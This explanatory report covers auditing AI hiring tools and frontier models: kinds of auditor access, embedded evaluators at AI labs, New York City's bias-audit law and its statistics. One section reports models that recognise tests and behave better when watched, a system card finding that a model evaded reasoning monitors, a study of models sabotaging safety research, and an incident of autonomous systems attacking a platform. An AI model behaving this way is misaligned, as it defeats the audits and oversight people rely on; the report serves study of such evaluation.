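### What each kind of access can settle

For the employer's three duties, an auditor could learn roughly the following:

| What the auditor sees | Published selection rates | Notice before scoring | Adequate oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | That rates exist | What the notice says | What the policy says |
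| Black-box queries | Nothing | Whether a notice arrives | Very little |
| Decision logs | Whether the rates are right | Whether each notice came first | Signs of carelessness |
| Model internals | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Training data | Nothing | Nothing | Which mistakes to expect |
| Staff and internal records | Who is missing from the count | Who is missing from the log | How recruiters really work |

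Published documents can mislead even when every sentence in them is defensible. In a public report of August 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one indicator. A reader of the public version would probably have assumed a lower figure.

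Black-box queries are useful for checking the notice duty, provided the auditor applies for the job the same way as everyone else. If a single invented application sent through the outside jobs board got no notice, it would expose a fault that doesn't show in the employer's own log. If a notice does arrive, the auditor can't tell whether the tool had already scored the application, or whether a recruiter or the tool made the decision.

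Queries are best for testing claims about how a system treats different people. The auditor can send pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and compare the scores. This test is more relevant to discrimination law than to the three duties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that black-box access isn't enough. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try, and an auditor who never thinks of career breaks won't find a fault in how the system scores them.

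An auditor can determine from decision logs whether the publication and notice duties were met, if a check against the jobs board's list confirms that the logs are complete. Short reading times in the logs are evidence that a recruiter didn't exercise proper oversight, but long reading times don't prove that she did.

Model internals are nearly useless for auditing this employer, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, contain no record of whom the employer notified. Internals matter when the claim is about what a system could do. Suppose a frontier developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. Queries may show only that the model refuses, or that a separate filter blocks its answers. With access to the internals, called white-box access, the auditor can study the model without the filter, or train it a little further to see whether it has the dangerous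 knowledge.

Training data mostly helps the auditor explain faults found some other way. If the tool marks down applicants for career breaks, the past hiring decisions in its training data may show why. The auditor can also check whether the test cases were already in the training data. If they were, a good score means very little.

The oversight duty depends most on people. A recruiter can tell the auditor that her manager expects 800 decisions by Friday, and the auditor can confirm it in the manager's emails, but she may be afraid to say so in front of her employer. For these three duties, the mail log and a private interview with the recruiter would be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights.

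### Matching the audited system to the one in use

Everything the auditor sees must concern the system that makes the real decisions. For example, the vendor switched to version 4 in April without announcing it, so an auditor who tested a copy of version 3 in June would have examined software that no longer screened anyone.

Version control, in which software records every change with its date and author, is the usual starting point. The auditor can also compare fingerprints of the tested files and the files in use. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The comparison must cover everything that affects a decision. If the employer raises the pass mark from 70 to 75 after the audit, fewer people get interviews even though the model's fingerprint stays the same. When the tool runs on the vendor's own servers, the auditor must trust the vendor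 about which version is running, unless secure hardware attests to it.

The auditor can check more directly by replaying live decisions, which means running real applications from the log through the audited copy and comparing the results with the logged scores. If version 4 scores 2% of applications differently, 100 replays have about an 87% chance of revealing the switch, and 200 have about a 98% chance. This works well for a tool that always gives the same application the same score. Many language models give varying answers to the same input, so the auditor would have to compare the pattern of answers over many runs.

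Auditing every update again would cost too much, but ignoring updates would make the audit worthless within months. A workable compromise is to agree in advance which changes invalidate the earlier conclusion, such as retraining or a new pass mark, and to rerun last month's applications after any other change. If three of 1,000 decisions differ, the findings on selection rates probably still hold. The oversight finding is easier to invalidate, because a redesigned screen can make a recruiter careless without changing any scores.

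The auditor also shouldn't announce which period it will examine. An employer that knows the auditor will examine the second week of June can ask its recruiters to read carefully that week. An auditor with standing access to the logs can choose any week after it has passed, which costs much less than the surprise visits to factories in Gujarat.

Frontier developers may be using systems that the public has never seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the common practice of testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a company's staff may use a model long before then, and that some of the worst risks could arise inside the company. Its example is the recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform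 for sharing AI models. Tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Even when the auditor has the right version, a behavioural audit assumes that the system treats the auditor's cases like any others. Volkswagen violated this assumption by designing diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests but not on the road. A language model may come to distinguish tests from real work even if nobody intended it to.

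Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests will see about one failure, whereas 1,000 real tasks would produce about 20. Running 10,000 tests would measure the 0.1% failure rate in tests more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the result closer to the 2% rate in real tasks.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That is reasonable for a hiring tool that calculates a score from a CV, as long as the auditor tests the right version. It no longer holds for the most capable models. In the safety report published with its new models, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning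 (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). The model may behave just as well in real use, but clean test results and clean reasoning transcripts are now weaker evidence that it does.

Access affects whether an auditor can notice a problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. The team could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A model's reasoning is one of the few places that may show whether it has identified a task as a likely test, so the team had less evidence about GPT-5.

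If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind won't fix the problem. Records of what the model did on real tasks are better evidence, because it had less reason to think it was being tested. The company holds those records, which is a large part of the argument for placing auditors inside it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The older arrangements gave outside testers little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential, so a tester could have had trouble explaining what it had to leave out. OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish their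 results.

In reviewing Anthropic, METR at first worked mainly from documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The weakness of this method is that an evaluator has to know what to ask.

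Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them (see also Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

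OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, sets out something more limited. Four organisations each examine an agreed subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
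- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chooses the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience, and thinks this looks like contract work. Goodfire's role is closer to a validator's than an auditor's, although it will publish some findings.

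Transluce has been unusually open about the terms of its pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can use some of its own tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

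Critics focused on what the assessors can't see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

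The rule about employees would be a serious defect in a compulsory audit. In the hiring example, a recruiter could report the manager's 800 decisions by Friday only with her employer's knowledge, and many recruiters wouldn't report them on those terms. But no law required OpenAI to admit these assessors, and none of the arrangements is a compliance audit.

### What the evaluators may publish

All the assessors can be overruled on details but have some right to tell readers when this happens. For example, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't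 discuss.

METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that statement. Readers still can't examine the evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

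Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Good auditors look for corroboration anyway, but the company they are auditing controls much of it.

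Transluce can examine models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about them. This is the most troubling restriction, because Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluators is that severe risks can arise before release.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's September principles, in which it already asked for time to fix findings first. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less for missing notices, because more applicants go without one every week. Illinois gives developers 30 days to publish an audit report, and the EU gives platforms three months. A privately negotiated delay should have a fixed limit too.

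### Secrets and the choice of evidence

Producers have real reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is partly about safety and partly about competition, and an outsider can't tell how much each influenced a particular redaction. An employer also has to protect the privacy of its applicants, who did not submit their CVs for auditing.

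These reasons justify keeping information out of a public report, but usually not withholding it from the auditor. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deep access without leaking secrets. An interface can let them run any analysis on a model without copying its weights, a secure room can keep files on site, and a contract can penalise leaks. Cryptography may sometimes remove the need to reveal the data. In the hiring case, the auditor could compare the jobs board's list with the mail log on the employer's premises and take away only the counts.

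Evaluators can take precautions of their own. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's output. Outside experts advise it on security, and it tests its defences at least once a year. METR also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, so the people who know most about a company are often the least free to discuss it outside an official report.

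The producer's weakest claim is that it should choose the evidence. If the employer picks 50 applicants for the auditor to check, they could all come from the 970 who received notices. The employer could even hand over 900 files and still hide the missing notices. A random sample of 50 would be better evidence, so the auditor should care more about who selected the files than about how many it receives. When the producer refuses a request, the auditor should publish the refusal and, if the missing evidence matters, decline to give reasonable assurance.

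Someone outside the company also needs to read the parts of an audit report that are redacted for the public. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI calls this committee independent, but it is still part of the organisation's own governance. Illinois requires developers to send the state only the redacted copy of the audit report. A regulator that wanted to check a finding would lack the evidence behind it, so Illinois would do better to receive the full report in confidence.

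## Testing decisions with statistics: New York City's bias audits

Once an auditor has a complete decision log, they must interpret it. If fewer women than men got interviews, the cause could be a fault in the tool, chance in one round of hiring or a real difference in qualifications. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires auditors to calculate such differences every year. After more than three years, there is some evidence about how well compulsory AI audits work.

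### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for one of the employer's jobs, and the tool recommends 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Men have a ratio of 1 because their selection rate is the highest.

Under US federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to. The women in this example are exactly at the four-fifths threshold, and one fewer recommendation would have lowered their ratio to 0.78. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures to explain the rule, and notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission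 (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

One reason for caution is that the ratio depends heavily on how many people the tool selects. If it selects 99 of 100 men and 95 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.96, close to parity, even though the tool rejects women five times as often as men. If it selects two of 100 men and one of 100 women, the ratio is only 0.5, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

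### How much could be chance

The rates of 50% and 40% are exact for these 200 people, so an employer that only has to publish them needn't worry about sampling error. That error matters when someone wants to know how the tool treats men and women in general, because a different 200 applicants would have produced a different ratio.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying ratio. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

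√((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people selected. Here that is √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50), or about 0.158. Multiplying by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 1.36. Dividing 0.8 by this factor gives 0.59, and multiplying gives 1.09. The data therefore fit a tool that strongly favors men, and they also fit one that slightly favors women.

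More applicants narrow the range, but slowly:

| Applicants | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men, 100 women | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| 600 men, 400 women | 20% and 15% | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.995 |

The last row covers all 1,000 of the employer's applications. The true ratio there could easily be above 0.8, even though the measured ratio is below it.

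Treating 0.8 as a pass mark for small groups therefore produces many errors. If a tool's true selection rate is 50% for both men and women, an audit of 100 men and 100 women will still show one sex's rate below 0.8 times the other's about 11% of the time. If the true rates are 35% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.7, the same audit will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher about a fifth of the time.

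### Applicants of unrecorded sex

Suppose the tool also rejected 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 40 of 120 women, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all 20 were men, it selected 50 of 120 men, or 42%, and the ratio rises to 0.96. An even split leaves it at 0.8. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.96.

This range comes from missing answers, not sampling error, so recruiting more applicants won't shrink it if the same share leave the question blank. Sampling error widens the range further. Applying the earlier formula at each end gives plausible values from about 0.48 to 1.32, which is too wide to be very useful.

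People who don't state their sex or race may differ from those who do. Some, for example, may leave the question blank because they expect discrimination. It is therefore safer for the auditor to publish the range than to assume that the 20 resemble everyone else, and to include how many of the unrecorded applicants the tool selected. Readers who don't know that the tool rejected all 20 also have to consider that it selected some or all of them, which raises the upper limit from 0.96 to 1 or more.

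Missing records affect conclusions about small groups the most. In an example that New York City published with its rules, a tool assesses 1,390 men, 1,181 women and 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The ratio for women is 0.98, and it would fall only to 0.81 even if all 250 were women whom the tool rejected. But the example includes just 41 Native American applicants, with a ratio of 0.85. If all 250 were Native Americans whom the tool rejected, that ratio would fall to 0.12. That is implausible, but a few dozen such people would be enough to change the result.

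### What a clean sample shows

Some audits look for individual violations, such as missing notices. If an auditor checks n decisions at random and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n decisions are free of violations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

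A clean sample of 50 notices therefore puts the rate of missing notices below about 6%, and a clean sample of 300 puts it below 1%. The first result is compatible with the employer's true rate of 3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or more, at most one audit in 20 would produce a clean sample.

The rule only works if every decision had an equal chance of selection, which is impossible if the mail log omits the jobs board's applicants. The decisions must also be independent of one another. Suppose the auditor picks ten days at random and checks 30 decisions from each. If faults tend to affect everyone who applied on the same day, those 300 decisions may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones.

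Ruling out rare harms requires very large samples. Showing that a fault affects fewer than one applicant in 100,000 would take about 300,000 decisions without a fault, which a single employer may not make in a century. If a general-purpose model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests. That rate may be tolerable when a failure means clumsy advice, but not when it means helping someone with a weapon.

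Results also stop applying when the system changes. If half of a clean sample of 300 decisions comes from before the vendor's switch to version 4, only the other 150 are evidence about the current version, and the limit for that version rises from 1% to 2%. Strictly speaking, the 2% limit applies only to the period the auditor sampled, because next year's applicants may differ from this year's.

### Why a disparity doesn't settle a legal claim

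Even a large, certain disparity does not settle whether an employer broke the law. In an American "disparate impact" case, the applicant identifies a hiring practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if this defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparity.

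Two tools with the same ratio of 0.8 can lead to different verdicts on discrimination. One might require a forklift licence for a job driving forklifts, and fewer women than men may have one. The other might mark applicants down for career breaks that have no bearing on how well they would do the job. The ratio alone doesn't show this difference, so to assess discrimination an auditor has to find out what the tool rewards and whether the job requires it.

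A good ratio doesn't clear an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse a written test that had screened out Black candidates at a higher rate. A woman rejected because of her sex also has a claim, even if the employer hires men and women at the same rate.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which makes private lawsuits and local enforcement more important. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) doesn't limit an applicant's right to sue or the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights.

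### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in screening people for jobs or promotions. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

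Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. The law applies if the score counts for 40% of a decision and two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. The employer in the hiring example could argue that its tool is exempt because the recruiter's judgment matters most. The recruiter's four-second confirmations suggest otherwise, but someone would have to see the log to know about them.

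The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rule disqualifies anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, "at any point during the bias audit", has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An auditor could therefore join the vendor a week after the audit ends. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, which puts pressure on the auditor.

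The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. The auditor must also state how many people were left out of the calculations because their category was unknown, but need not state how many of them the tool selected.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. This rate can miss disparities in who is selected. In the employer's pool of 600 men and 400 women, 300 men and 200 women might score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 180, and they are 120 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues make the same objection and recommend measuring disparities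 across the whole range of scores.

Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A bias audit under the law would not have tested for age discrimination.

The law sets no pass mark. In the city's own example of a tool that scores "culture fit", ten of the 14 combined groups have ratios below 0.8, and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, but the employer could still legally use the tool. Some of the ratios mean little because the groups are so small. The example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would be 1.

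Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they give a reason and publish the group's size and rate. A minimum number of people would be a better test. The four women in that example are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio even though it is nearly meaningless. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure quite well.

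Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributes its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data from elsewhere and must explain how it was obtained. The rule doesn't define "statistically significant", a term that usually describes a result, not a set of records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as records from particular periods, as long as they disclose the exclusion.

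Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and keep all this information online for at least six months after last using it. An audit expires after a year, but the rule does not expressly require a new one when the vendor updates the software.

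New York's notice duty is easier to meet than the one in the hiring example. An employer can post the notice on its careers page 10 business days before using the tool, without contacting candidates individually. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

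### When a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) investigated how many employers were obeying the law a few months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

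The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of automated tools. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

About 95% of the employers had no audit online, but they weren't necessarily all breaking the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

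After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 published reports with 386 ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But employers decide whether to publish, so these reports are not a random sample. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

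An employer with bad audit results has a strong reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers that obey the law therefore face more legal risk than they would if they withheld their results, at least while the city rarely checks.

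### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, after spending hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. One report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to process applications, according to an industry report they cite. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this is another case of null compliance.

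Their results were less favorable than the earlier ones, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An audit with two dozen ratios counts towards that figure even if only one is low, so this is consistent with the finding of nine low ratios among 386. Some of the low ratios could also be due to chance in small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

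Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each ratio. For a group with a applicants and s selections, and x people of unknown category, they assumed that all x might belong to that group. Its selection rate then lies between

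s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x),

where the lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all x people and the upper limit that it selected them all. Dividing both by the highest group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio. Applied to the example with 20 people of unrecorded sex, this gives a range for women of 0.67 to 1. The upper limit is higher than 0.96 because the formula allows for the possibility that the tool selected all 20, and because it leaves the men's rate unchanged.

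By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The 70% is better read as a measure of the uncertainty in the audits than as an estimate of how many tools are biased. Auditors could narrow the range with little effort by reporting the selection rate for people of unknown category, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

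About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data was close to worthless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make the groups look similar whatever the real tool did. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Pooling causes a different problem. Suppose a large employer selects 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women, while a small one using the same tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The small employer's ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.9, because together they selected 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women. The small employer can lawfully post the pooled audit, and an applicant reading it could not tell that the employer selects women at half the rate of men. Pooling does let auditors measure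 small groups more accurately, so requiring both sets of figures would be better than banning it.

Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers had posted audits of tools from the same vendor, HireVue, with some identical results. They suspected that the audits shared data but couldn't confirm it. They could rarely tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

The ratio's denominator is the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, mostly because auditors had chosen a different comparison group. The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. Some employers and auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the old one couldn't compare them.

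Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The law doesn't define a pass, so auditors can set their own criteria.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

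The Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check, and the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences of judgment alone. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which performs these audits and produced the HireVue audits with identical results, so they have an interest in how strictly the city reads the rules.

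The 17 are potential problems, and one company could account for several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 also aren't a fair sample of employers. DCWP took them from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so every company had posted something. The comparison shows that the city's reviewers missed a lot, but it doesn't cover employers that posted no audit.

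DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls, according to DLA Piper. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer. Even a perfect helpline would have limited value, because applicants can't easily tell whether a tool scored them, let alone whether the law covers the tool.

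Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since the law's enforcement section lets the city go to court over violations and doesn't mention complaints. DCWP blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The claim about violations is weak reassurance, since DCWP had found one problem where the state found 17.

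DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, check that employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

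The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes Sam Levine's first ten months as commissioner. Levine used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and its new Research and Analytics Division can support complicated, data-driven investigations. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

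More analysts will help the department read published audits, but finding employers that should have published one and didn't is harder. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. The department could then spot expired audits without waiting for a complaint, although employers that consider themselves exempt still wouldn't register. The city could require those employers to file a short statement of how much weight they give the tool's output. Investigators could compare the statement with the recruiters' logs. If an employer claimed that its recruiter's judgment came first but the log showed 820 confirmations at four seconds each, the employer would have to explain the discrepancy.

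## Proving properties of a system and its records

An auditor who checks 300 notices has about a 22% chance of missing a fault that affects one applicant in 200. A mathematical proof can cover every applicant in the log, and a proof about a program can cover every log the program might receive. Four methods offer something like this certainty. Formal verification proves what a program does with any input, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the result of a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Secure hardware attests to which program ran. Signed records let a second party rerun a decision later.

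### Formal verification

Suppose the employer puts a small program, called a gate, in front of its hiring tool. The gate receives an applicant's number, the current time and the mail log. It releases the application for scoring only if the log records a notice delivered to that applicant at least 10 business days earlier.

To verify the gate, an engineer first writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For every applicant, time and log, the gate must release an application only if the log contains a notice delivered to that applicant at least 10 business days before the release. The engineer then checks the two possible cases. If the gate finds such a notice, it releases the application, and the specification is met because the notice is in the log. If it finds none, it holds the application back, and the specification is met because nothing was released.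 This proves that the gate meets the specification for every possible log, without testing it on any particular one.

A gate that never released anyone would satisfy the same specification, so the engineer also needs to state that the gate releases everyone who received a notice in time. Statements like this are easy to forget, and proving the first one won't reveal the omission.

Real programs have loops and too many paths to list, so engineers write their proofs in a formal language such as Rocq or Lean. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof-writing therefore suits language models, because the kernel rejects their invalid proofs and they can try again.

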